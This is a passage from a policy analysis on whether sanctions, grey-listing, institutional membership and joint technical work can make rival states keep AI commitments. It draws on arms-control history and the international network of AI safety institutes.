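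The two sides were largely answering different questions. Pape asked what sanctions achieve by themselves, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether sanctions contributed to the outcome. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that sanctions rarely achieve ambitious goals unless backed by force. A government that has ruled out force should give more weight to Pape's answer.

Neither study provides much evidence about threats that worked, though a sender would much prefer to succeed at that stage because it loses almost nothing. Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, searched newspapers and news archives for threats as well as sanctions. They found 1,412 cases, and in 567 of them the sender never went beyond a threat. Targets gave in wholly or partly in 27% of all cases. The success rate rises to 41% if negotiated settlements are counted, and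 to 56% if cases that were unresolved or had an unknown outcome are also left out. Of the 576 successes including settlements, 262 came before the sender had imposed anything.

These rates are higher partly because nearly half the cases are trade disputes, where the target usually weighs one sum of money against another. A negotiated settlement may also include concessions by the sender. So the 56% figure is no guide to how a government would respond to a demand it saw as a threat to its security.

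| Source | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 results from 174 episodes, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly met, with a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115 episodes, 1914–1990 | Significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues, strict definition | 1,412 threats and sanctions, 1945–2005 | Target gives in wholly or partly | 27% of all cases; 38% of those with a known outcome |
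| Morgan and colleagues, wide definition | The same | As above, or a negotiated settlement | 41% of all cases; 56% of those with a known outcome |

The largest current collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose fifth release lists 1,794 cases from 1950 to the end of 2025. Its compilers rate each objective of a sanction separately, from total success to failure, and publish no overall success rate with the release. They also leave out threats, so a count of successes from their data would miss every case in which the target gave in before sanctions were imposed.

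Morgan and colleagues also found that 51% of sanctions imposed or threatened by several states succeeded, compared with 31% of those by one state. Hufbauer and colleagues found no such difference overall, but they did find a clear one when the demand was large. Cooperation probably helps with large demands because it closes off other suppliers. But governments agree on sanctions most easily when the target has few friends, and such a target would also be weak against a single state.

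### States that the threat deters in advance

None of these collections includes states that wanted to do something forbidden but never began because of the likely penalty. Morgan and colleagues left such states out deliberately. American law, for example, threatens sanctions against any country that explodes a nuclear device. Most countries never wanted a bomb, so counting each one that refrains as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work.

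In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argued that the United States made its threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law and the government began to apply them regularly. He argued that sanctions have since deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, though they have failed to halt programmes already under way. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

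Threats of sanctions deter governments that believe them and depend on the United States for trade, arms or protection. The governments that defy the threat either depend on the United States very little or don't expect it to act. Sanctions therefore fall mainly on the states least likely to give in, and the record of imposed sanctions looks poor because it leaves out the states that the threat alone deterred.

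Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 governments are tempted to build a bomb. The threat of sanctions deters 14 of them. The other six go ahead and are sanctioned, and one of them gives up. The policy has stopped 15 of the 20 governments, but someone who counts only imposed sanctions would find one success in six, or 17%.

In his dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller tested this statistically and found that, once the sanctions laws were in place, countries that depended on the United States were less likely to seek a bomb. He also found an exception to the rule that sanctions come too late. A credible threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the danger of sanctions when it started. His cases are Taiwan and Pakistan. Pape had counted American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a failure because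 Taiwan promised to stop reprocessing nuclear fuel and then continued. But Taiwan ultimately did not build a bomb, so measured success rates also depend on when researchers assess the outcome.

Reviewers in the ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book found his evidence on sanctions convincing. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe a programme that never started. States that depended heavily on the United States often had its military protection too, so they had less need for a bomb, and most countries had joined the NPT by the 1980s. Miller's finding that dependence began to matter more after the laws changed is harder to explain by American protection, which was much older. Sanctions probably account for a good part of the decline, though exactly how much is uncertain.

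Research on threats in other fields supports the same conclusion. The data behind *Success of Economic Sanctions Threats* show that threats work much better when the sanctions would cost the target more. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American foreign aid, proposes that threats are more effective when the target already receives aid that the sender could withdraw.

### Which AI states depend on the sender

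If Miller is right, a threat of sanctions over AI would work best on governments that have not yet built dangerous systems and rely on the sender for something they can't easily replace. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which depend on the United States for their defence, fit this description, as do Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy American weapons and want American chips for large data centres. All five would probably take a clear rule seriously if Washington announced it before they had spent heavily on a forbidden project, but none of them is among the states whose compliance records most worry other governments.

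The threat of sanctions is much weaker against those states. Russia has already lost much of its Western trade, and Hufbauer and colleagues observed as early as 2007 that long-standing American sanctions on Iran and North Korea had left Washington little more to take away. The sender's strongest remaining threat is to keep existing sanctions in place, which works only if the target believes they could end.

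China sells a great deal to the United States and its allies, but those countries also rely on Chinese goods, so sanctions would be expensive for both sides. Past cases offer little guidance here, because in the median case that Hufbauer and colleagues studied, the sender's economy was about 105 times the size of the target's. American controls on AI chip sales to China mostly differ from sanctions of this kind, because they are meant to deny China a capability whether or not it changes its conduct. Pape called such measures strategic embargoes and excluded them from his count.

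No government could easily coerce the United States over AI. In Morgan and colleagues' data, the United States is the most frequent target of sanctions and threats of sanctions, with 103 cases, but many of these were probably trade disputes. A European government that threatened the United States over an AI commitment would be threatening the country that supplies most of its AI.

So economic threats work best against friendly and middle-sized states. They could still be useful if the next dangerous project starts in one of those states, or if a company moves to one to escape stricter rules at home.

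### Grey-listing

Governments put economic pressure on states through the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) without any single government ordering a penalty. This intergovernmental body sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries assess each country's laws and how well its authorities apply them. A country that does badly normally gets about a year to improve. If serious gaps remain, the FATF adds it to a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list, and its government commits to a plan with deadlines.

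A country leaves the grey list by completing its plan. Assessors visit to confirm that the reforms are real and likely to last, and the FATF's members then agree to remove it. The FATF keeps a separate black list for the worst cases and calls on governments to take protective measures against those countries. It makes no such call for grey-listed countries, but banks and investors read the grey list and may check customers from listed countries more closely, charge them more or take their business elsewhere.

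The political scientist Julia Morse has found that listed governments become more likely to adopt laws against terrorist financing. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund have estimated that listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country. Their estimate is uncertain because countries with weak financial controls often have other problems that would drive investors away, and no statistical comparison can fully account for them.

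Grey-listing handles relief better than most sanctions do. A listed government knows from the start what it has to do to get off the list, and a change of president in one country can't easily undo that arrangement. Grey-listing also does little harm to the countries imposing it, so they are less tempted to back down.

Critics object that a government can pass a model law and open a new office in a few months, while prosecutors bring no cases and illicit money keeps moving through the same banks. Some governments have also used their new laws against charities and political opponents. The FATF now assesses results separately from legislation, which makes it harder to feign compliance, though a determined government can still mislead assessors during a two-week visit.

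An AI version would need an agreed standard, which the Seoul ministers hoped for but did not produce. It would also need private firms with a reason to care about the list. Cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers might play the role that banks play in finance. Compliance that exists only on paper would be a worse problem than in banking. A country can have an excellent AI law while a military laboratory trains models without restriction, and a laboratory that doesn't borrow abroad or rent foreign computers has little to fear from a list.

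### The 2015 agreement on commercial cyber espionage

The closest precedent for threatening China over a digital technology concerns the theft of business secrets. American officials had complained for years that Chinese state hackers were stealing designs and negotiating plans from American companies and passing them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with such thefts. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and companies that carried out or profited from serious cyber attacks, including the theft of trade secrets.

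At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, American newspapers reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies. Sanctions just before the visit would have embarrassed Xi badly. China sent its senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for several days of urgent talks. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with investigations and to hold regular ministerial talks. The United States did not impose the sanctions.

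The promise left both governments free to spy on each other for national security, and it gave neither the right to inspect anything. An aircraft design is useful to both an air force and an airliner manufacturer, so whether a theft broke the promise would often depend on what the thief meant to do with the design.

Private security companies, which learn of break-ins when clients call them for help, then reported a steep fall in intrusions by groups based in China. The threat of sanctions may explain only part of this fall, since the security company FireEye found that it had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The criminal charges and earlier public exposure of the hackers may have started it. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and punishing corruption, and both efforts would have curbed officers who stole secrets on the side for private buyers. Some intrusions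 may also have gone undetected, if the work passed from careless military units to more skilful intelligence officers.

These explanations could all be true, and the threat could still have had some effect. The timing of Meng's journey strongly suggests that the threat influenced the promise. The evidence that the threat changed what Chinese hackers did is much weaker.

The restraint didn't last in any case. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a long hacking campaign against companies in many countries. China denied stealing commercial secrets. By then the United States had put heavy tariffs on Chinese goods, partly because of cyber theft, so China was already being punished heavily and had less to gain by holding back. It is still unclear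 whether the intrusions returned because relations had soured or had never really stopped.

Under the coding rules of Morgan and colleagues, the 2015 episode would probably count as a success at the threat stage, since a case closes when the target satisfies the sender and a later relapse doesn't reopen it. Pape would probably have called it indeterminate, because other explanations for the fall are at least as good. The threat did secure a clear promise from a powerful rival within a month. But neither government had set up a way to check whether the other was keeping it, and by the time relations broke down, the United States had already used much of the penalty meant to enforce it.

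## Admitting a distrusted state as a member

China's 2015 promise on commercial hacking came with ministerial talks but no organisation, reporting duty or permanent staff. Governments often hope that membership of a standing body will hold a distrusted state to its commitments better than a promise alone. In the compliance condition, membership can do more than raise c. A duty to report makes cheating easier to detect, and the prospect of disgrace in front of the other members adds to the punishment. Membership may also change what a state wants, which the condition treats as fixed.

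Reporting is useful even when nobody fully trusts the reports. A government that has to declare its chemical plants must first find out what they make. If it lies, outsiders can compare its written statement with other evidence, as inspectors later did with Syria's declarations. The officials who write the reports and attend the meetings also acquire expertise, foreign contacts and perhaps a department of their own over the years. They will usually argue at home for keeping the rules, if only because their influence depends on it. Generals who want to cheat then have opponents inside the government, though they can avoid that opposition by hiding their plans from these officials.

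The benefits of membership restrain a state only if the other members are willing to withdraw them. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, suspended its Russian delegation's voting rights. Russia stopped paying its contributions in 2017, which caused a large budget shortfall. The assembly restored the rights in 2019, although Russia still held Crimea. The organisation expelled Russia only in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

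### Terms of entry

Russia joined the Council of Europe in 1996, during its first war in Chechnya. Two years earlier, lawyers appointed by the Council's assembly had reported that Russian law did not meet the organisation's standards, but the members hoped that Russia would improve faster as a member. It did improve in one respect by stopping executions in the late 1990s, although it never abolished the death penalty in law as it had promised. In 2009 its constitutional court extended the moratorium on executions, partly because of the promises Russia had made on joining.

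Before it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, China had to negotiate for fifteen years, cut tariffs, rewrite many of its laws and accept special terms, including regular reviews of its performance during its first decade as a member. The other members' leverage was greatest just before they let China in. American officials have complained ever since that China subsidises state companies and presses foreign ones to hand over technology.

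An observer can attend and speak but not vote, so the members risk little by inviting one. The observer also loses little if they expel it.

| Form of admission | What the state does first | Power to block decisions | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Signs | Same as any member | It takes the prestige and changes nothing |
| Conditional | Changes its laws or conduct | Same as any member, after entry | Reform stops once it is inside |
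| Observer | Very little | None | It feels no duty to follow the rules |
| Small strict group that widens later | Accepts rules that others wrote | Limited while the founders have a majority | It never joins, or joins a rival body |

Many organisations have grown from a small core of members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) gave a rational-choice explanation in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. If the keenest states begin alone, they can set demanding rules before the reluctant ones have a vote.

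Suppose seven governments are deciding what share of their largest AI training runs to open to outside testers, and they would prefer 60, 50, 40, 20, 10, 10 and 0% (the numbers are invented). If all seven start the group together and decide by majority vote, they will probably settle on the middle preference, 20%. If the three that prefer the highest shares start alone, they will settle on 50%, and anyone who joins later has to accept that. Many international bodies decide by consensus, which could let the seventh government hold all the others at 0%.

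But if every country has the same number of runs, three countries that each open 50% of theirs open hardly more in total than seven that each open 20%. All the runs the small group opens are also in the countries that worried the others least. Starting with a small group works well only if the reluctant states later want to join. The European Union could offer applicants a huge market, but no AI body yet has anything comparable to offer China or Russia.

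### China's entry into arms control

In *Social States* (2008), the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argued that taking part in security institutions between 1980 and 2000 changed Chinese diplomats in ways that threats and payments do not explain. China had few arms control specialists when it took its seat at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 1980. It had to train people to write speeches and working papers, and at first they largely copied what other delegations did. By 1997 the foreign ministry had an arms control department.

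Johnston examines why China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996. By then the United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and China 45, so the treaty would preserve a large American advantage in warhead design. Johnston found no payment or threat big enough to explain the decision. He concluded that China signed mainly to avoid being seen as the state obstructing a treaty that most of the world supported. The concession was smaller than it first appears, because China finished a last series of tests before signing and has never ratified the treaty.

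The effect of criticism seems to depend a good deal on who delivers it. Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten (2018) studied the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members recommend improvements to one another's human rights practices. Governments criticized their strategic partners less harshly, but they were more likely to accept a recommendation from a partner than a similar one from a rival. In *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman argued that criticism from a rival can backfire, because leaders win support at home by defying it. Accepting a recommendation is only a statement, and a government may not act on it. Still, an AI body made up of America and its closest allies could probably offer Beijing only criticism from rivals, which Beijing finds easiest to dismiss.

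Evan Medeiros gave more credit to bargaining. His *Reluctant Restraint* (2007) traces how China came to limit its exports of nuclear and missile technology, and finds that American pressure and inducements were the most consistent influence. In 1997, for example, China promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran while Washington was offering to open trade in American reactor technology. Chinese practice improved slowly, and more for nuclear goods than for missiles. The improvement also depended on officials writing export laws and building agencies to enforce them.

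These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Johnston chose cases in which the United States offered little, while Medeiros studied sales that Washington badly wanted to stop. Concern for its image may have been enough to make China sign a treaty it found acceptable, but it was not enough to make China give up profitable exports to friendly governments.

China applied to join two export-control groups in 2004. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it, but the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose members coordinate limits on missile exports, turned it down because some members doubted its export controls. Since joining the nuclear group, China has supplied Pakistan with more reactors, claiming that an older agreement covered them, and has used the group's consensus rule to keep India out. For missile exports, it applies its own control list, and American officials have repeatedly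 accused Chinese companies of selling missile parts. China's record on nuclear exports is better than its record on missile exports, but this was already true in 2004 and was one reason the nuclear group admitted it.

### Whether membership causes good conduct

A selection effect is the tendency of states to join agreements they would have obeyed anyway. The best-known dispute about its size concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign transactions such as imports. In data covering up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997, governments that had made this promise imposed restrictions in 26% of the years observed, compared with 76% for other governments. Beth Simmons, who first analysed these data, estimated in 2000 that the promise reduced the chance of restrictions by up to 27 percentage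 points after allowing for measurable differences between countries.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that much of the change came before countries signed. In roughly the four years before signing, the share of countries with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%. Fund officials usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions, so they were selecting the governments most likely to comply.

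Von Stein then used a statistical model that accounts for causes nobody can measure, such as how strongly a government believes in open markets. In the first year after a country lifted its restrictions, the promise reduced the chance of their return by 13 percentage points. After that, the effect almost vanished. She concluded that the Fund's main contribution was to screen applicants and help governments become able to comply. If the conditions that led a government to sign changed afterwards, its signature would do little to keep it in compliance.

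Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that screening and constraint can happen together. A government may clean up its practices before signing because it expects to be bound, so the treaty is partly responsible for the early improvement. They also found that von Stein's model contained a variable that predicted signature almost perfectly, which makes such estimates unreliable. Adding her correction for selection lowered the first-year effect only from about 14 to about 10 percentage points. Most of the gap between her results and the original ones came from other choices, chiefly how each model treated the passage of time. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, they found effects close to the original estimate.

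Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but one result in their reply is more relevant to distrusted states. Using von Stein's model, they estimated that the promise would reduce the chance of restrictions by about 10 percentage points for a typical outsider and about 14 for a typical member. The margins of error overlap heavily, so the difference may not be real. If it is, membership changes the behavior of reluctant states a little less than the record of existing members implies. All of this evidence concerns currency rules, and no government's survival depended on them.

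### The Soviet Union and the Biological Weapons Convention

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Britain gave up its offensive programme in the 1950s, and President Nixon ended the American one in 1969. In 1972 all three signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention did not provide for inspections. Moscow had long refused to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments thought that biological weapons had little military value anyway. A member that suspected another could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

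Soviet leaders then expanded their biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s they set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, and hid much of the new work inside it. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

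In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the next year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several Western scientists found this plausible. Matthew Meselson and colleagues settled the matter only in 1994, when they showed that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

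Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private. British and American experts visited four Soviet laboratories in January 1991, but their hosts had cleaned up beforehand and denied any weapons work. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the programme to end. Russia agreed that year to further visits, but the arrangement soon broke down, and foreigners never got into the main military laboratories. American officials have said since 2021 that Russia still has an offensive programme.

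This history is central to *AI Dialogue with China*, which the R Street Institute, an American think tank, published in 2026, a week before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The paper recommended that Washington talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing that limits either side, and favoured crisis channels and voluntary norms. Its other precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, which Japan abandoned in the 1930s after its rivals had spent years designing fleets to fit the limits. The paper argued that in both cases the honest parties were held back while the defector gained an edge, and that the same would happen with AI because outsiders can't tell a research programme that complies from one that doesn't.

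The Soviet case supports only part of this argument. R Street Institute wrote that the Soviet Union began secret development immediately after signing, but the programme was some forty years older than the treaty. The treaty also didn't disarm the West, since Britain and the United States had already given up these weapons for their own reasons. But it did reassure people who should have stayed suspicious. If Moscow had refused to sign, Western governments would probably have watched it more closely and spent more on vaccines and detection.

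Exclusion would not have exposed the programme directly, since the evidence came from an accident, intelligence work and defectors, none of which depended on Soviet membership. It probably would not have stopped the programme either. Had the Soviet Union been outside the convention, it would not have been breaking a promise made under it. The Americans would therefore have had less standing to demand an explanation in 1980, and Gorbachev and Yeltsin would have had less to be embarrassed about ten years later. But that embarrassment came only after a defection, when the convention had been in force for some fifteen years. Inspections might have shortened the delay, though the 1991 visits suggest that determined hosts could still have hidden a great deal.

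R Street is right that a government should not give up something valuable in return for a promise it can't check. That is a reason to refuse an unverified cap on AI training, which would require an honest party to give up a great deal. But an honest government loses almost nothing if the other side breaks an agreement to report AI accidents or to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, so the argument is a poor reason to refuse those agreements. R Street's own model of useful dialogue, the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, was set up under a memorandum that the two governments signed in 1963.

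### From Bletchley to the institute network

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit despite fierce opposition. Some American officials reportedly opposed the invitation too, according to Elmgren and Guest in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* As a compromise, Britain invited Chinese officials to only some of the meetings. China sent a vice minister of science and technology. At the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities.

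Governments agreed at Seoul in May 2024 to link these institutes in a network. Chinese representatives attended the summit but did not sign the agreement. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. A few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings as individuals.

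Nobody outside the governments concerned knows exactly why China was absent. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project, suggested that it was at least partly because China had no national institute. But Kenya and Australia had none either, and Kenya had not signed at Seoul, so the organisers were willing to make exceptions for governments they liked. Elmgren and Guest write that bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing to become the national institute, and that officials may have feared the embarrassment of copying a Western model to join a Western group and then being refused. If so, doubt about admission was discouraging China from building the institute that others wanted to deal with.

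China presented its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), in February 2025, alongside the Paris summit. In its Chinese name, development comes before safety. CnAISDA is a coalition of eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad. They could not identify any staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although some of its members did. Its leaders could credibly claim government support, but its exact place in the state was unclear.

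The association involves serious people, including Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Yao has publicly warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced the association's launch. In its launch document, the association went further than the New Delhi declaration by calling for early warning thresholds for systems that might threaten human existence.

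### The case for admitting CnAISDA

Singer and colleagues argue that ideas from Bletchley have already reached Chinese institutions. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed domestic safety commitments that closely resemble the ones companies made at Seoul. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework for managing severe risks, together with tests of Chinese and foreign models. It ran the tests on software written by the British institute. This looks much like the copying that Johnston saw among Chinese diplomats in Geneva. A seat in the network would give the people doing this work more standing at home and foreign institutes one official body to contact.

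But most of this happened while China was outside the network, so it is also evidence that ideas can spread without membership. Attendance at summits and contact between scientists may have been enough. The prospect of joining may also have helped, but that effect could fade if membership never comes.

*Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the same three researchers, raises several objections. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too. When CnAISDA reissued the domestic commitments in July 2025, DeepSeek was missing from the list. That March, the US government had put one of the association's members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from transferring technology to it. The listing would make an American official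 hesitate over a joint test, though it does not forbid conversation.

Admitting a distrusted state also risks giving away dangerous knowledge. Testers have to draw out everything a model can do, and the same techniques can help a developer build a stronger one. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, proposed three tiers of membership partly to deal with this risk. Core members would vote and see everything the network shares. Associates would see selected material and join working groups without a vote. Observers, which could include universities or companies, would join particular projects. China could be an associate, or a few Chinese institutions could be observers, in groups that last only as long as one project. The network could share definitions of an AI incident and software for running tests at little risk, while work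 on national security threats would stay among governments that already exchange intelligence.

Of the options proposed so far, giving CnAISDA a place on one such project looks the most sensible. It would show whether CnAISDA can deliver anything, such as test results on Chinese models that foreigners can reproduce, before anyone discusses giving it a vote. Full membership now would give a say over the network's work to a body that may be unable to bind the Chinese government or Chinese companies.

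### What broad and narrow groups have agreed

The network's membership has stayed narrow. It met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The official announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, listed the same ten members. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, also listed those ten in its account of the network's meeting in Seoul that year.

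By the Seoul meeting, the ten had completed their first joint guidance for outside evaluators. It covers how to define the purpose of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, draw out a model's full abilities and make results comparable between laboratories. An engineer could use this guidance, unlike the New Delhi declaration, which was much more widely endorsed.

The guidance is only advisory, so no member has to test a particular model or hold back one that does badly. The small group has gone into more technical detail than the large ones but requires hardly any more of governments. A shorter list of signatories also does not guarantee a firmer text. At Seoul, far more countries backed the ministers' statement on risk thresholds than the vaguer leaders' declaration. The network's narrow task and its use of technical staff may explain its advantage better than its small size does.

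Chinese evaluators can already read and use the guidance because the network has published it. But they have no say in the next version, and the ten members do not regularly see how Chinese laboratories test their models.

Breadth and depth conflict most when every member must accept the same duties. A wide group could agree to report serious AI incidents while a smaller group within it compared test results. But some states would have to accept a lower rank, and a government that feared being refused entry may not want membership without a vote. China also has an alternative, since it has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai.

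## Technical work with a rival

Scientists from hostile states can work together on a safety problem without either government joining the other's organisations. This requires less of both sides than membership, because neither gains a vote or has to accept a limit. One side might explain a safety device to the other. They might test a measuring instrument together, or agree on what the data show before politicians argue about them. The scientists also get to know each other, which may be useful in an emergency.

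In the compliance condition, a measuring method that both sides trust raises q, the chance of catching a violation, and lowers f, the chance of punishing a state that has complied. It does not change the gain from cheating.

### Locks and seismometers

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code from higher command. The United States began fitting them to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been just as dangerous to Americans, so US officials wanted Moscow to have the locks too and shared the basic designs. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) attributes this cooperation to a shared interest in preventing accidental escalation and to the simplicity of the early locks, which could be described without revealing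 anything about the weapons.

The Soviet Union later had its own locks. Outsiders can't tell how much the American information contributed, because Soviet leaders had always worried about controlling their officers and might have built locks without it.

Washington did not manage the same exchange with China or Pakistan. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) attributes this partly to the lack of earlier contact between experts. American officials also feared that better locks on Pakistan's weapons would encourage it to keep them at higher readiness, which could have increased overall risk.

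Seismologists had a harder task, because their governments disagreed about what instruments could detect. In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva to work out whether anyone could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed within two months on a network of about 170 land stations. A few months later, the Americans presented new data from underground tests suggesting that small explosions were harder to detect than the experts had thought. Soviet officials suspected the Americans of going back on the agreement.

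In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from the Western, Soviet and neutral countries. They designed a system for exchanging earthquake data and tested it. In 1984 they exchanged basic readings, such as the time a shock wave reached each station, and in 1991 they exchanged full recordings. In 1995 they began running an experimental network with its own data centre. Governments negotiated the test-ban treaty between 1994 and 1996 and took much of its monitoring system from this work.

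The group had been meeting for almost eighteen years before those negotiations began. Its work doesn't seem to have made governments want a ban, but it probably saved them several years once they did.

### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear explosions to 150 kilotons. Neither superpower ratified it at the time, though both said they would respect the limit. In the 1980s, the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded it.

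The disagreement was largely about geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y from its magnitude m with the formula m = a + b log₁₀Y, where b is about 0.75 and a depends on the rock. The ground under the American test site in Nevada absorbs more of the signal than the ground under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. If this made a difference of 0.3 units of magnitude, applying the Nevada formula to a Soviet test would overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5, so a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 375. American analysts did correct for geology, but specialists disagreed about the size of the correction.

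American officials preferred to measure a nuclear test's yield with a cable lowered into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and engineers calculate the yield from how fast it is crushed. Soviet officials preferred seismology, which doesn't require foreigners to work near a nuclear device. The two countries tried both methods in the Joint Verification Experiment. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September.

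In 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules that allowed both methods, and the treaty took effect that December, sixteen years after they had signed it. They hardly used the rules, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last test in October 1990 and the United States stopped testing in 1992.

A joint trial like this can make threats of punishment more effective by reassuring the honest side. In the base case of the compliance condition, a method that cut the yearly chance of wrongful punishment from 5% to 1% would lower the required detection rate from 21% to about 13%. The parties to the INF Treaty never held a comparable trial to settle the range of Russia's 9M729 missile.

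But the experiment is weak evidence that scientists can bring governments together, because the scientists removed an obstacle for two governments that were already trying to agree. Washington and Moscow had opened talks on nuclear testing in November 1987, and Mikhail Gorbachev had his own economic and political reasons for wanting arms control.

### Laboratory exchanges and Nunn-Lugar

Some of the weapons scientists who met during the experiment soon worked together on a much larger problem, preventing nuclear theft. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, its warheads and nuclear material were spread across several new countries whose governments could barely pay the guards. The directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in early 1992, and their staff then worked together on cameras, radiation detectors and inventories. Having met before probably helped,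 since the Russians were letting employees of their old enemy into some of their most secret towns.

In 1991 Congress passed a law, named after Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, to pay for disarmament in the former Soviet Union. The Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that the programme had helped Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan eliminate missiles and bombers under the first strategic arms reduction treaty, secure weapons storage sites, and build facilities for storing nuclear material and destroying chemical weapons. Separate science centres in Moscow and Kiev gave weapons scientists research grants so that they would not sell their knowledge.

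This was mostly help for governments that had agreed to disarm but couldn't afford to, a case Chayes and Chayes considered typical. It also had drawbacks for the donor. In 1999 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found that a related programme had paid some Russian scientists who were still working on weapons.

The contacts also did not survive renewed hostility. Russia let the main Nunn-Lugar agreement expire in 2013 and, after annexing Crimea, ended most of the joint work on nuclear security. A smaller exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began in 1994 and stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing warhead designs. In both cases the scientists had built good relations, but they needed their governments' permission to keep meeting.

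### The survey of Russian scientists

State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994, and Western governments feared that unpaid experts would move to countries that wanted weapons. Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, tested whether Western grants reduced that danger by surveying 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes across Russia.

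Deborah Ball presented the results at a lecture in December 2004. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 21% of the scientists would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received a Western grant and 25% among those who had never applied for one or had been refused. Each group made up half the sample, so the two figures average 18.5% rather than 21%, which suggests that the researchers calculated the percentages in slightly different ways.

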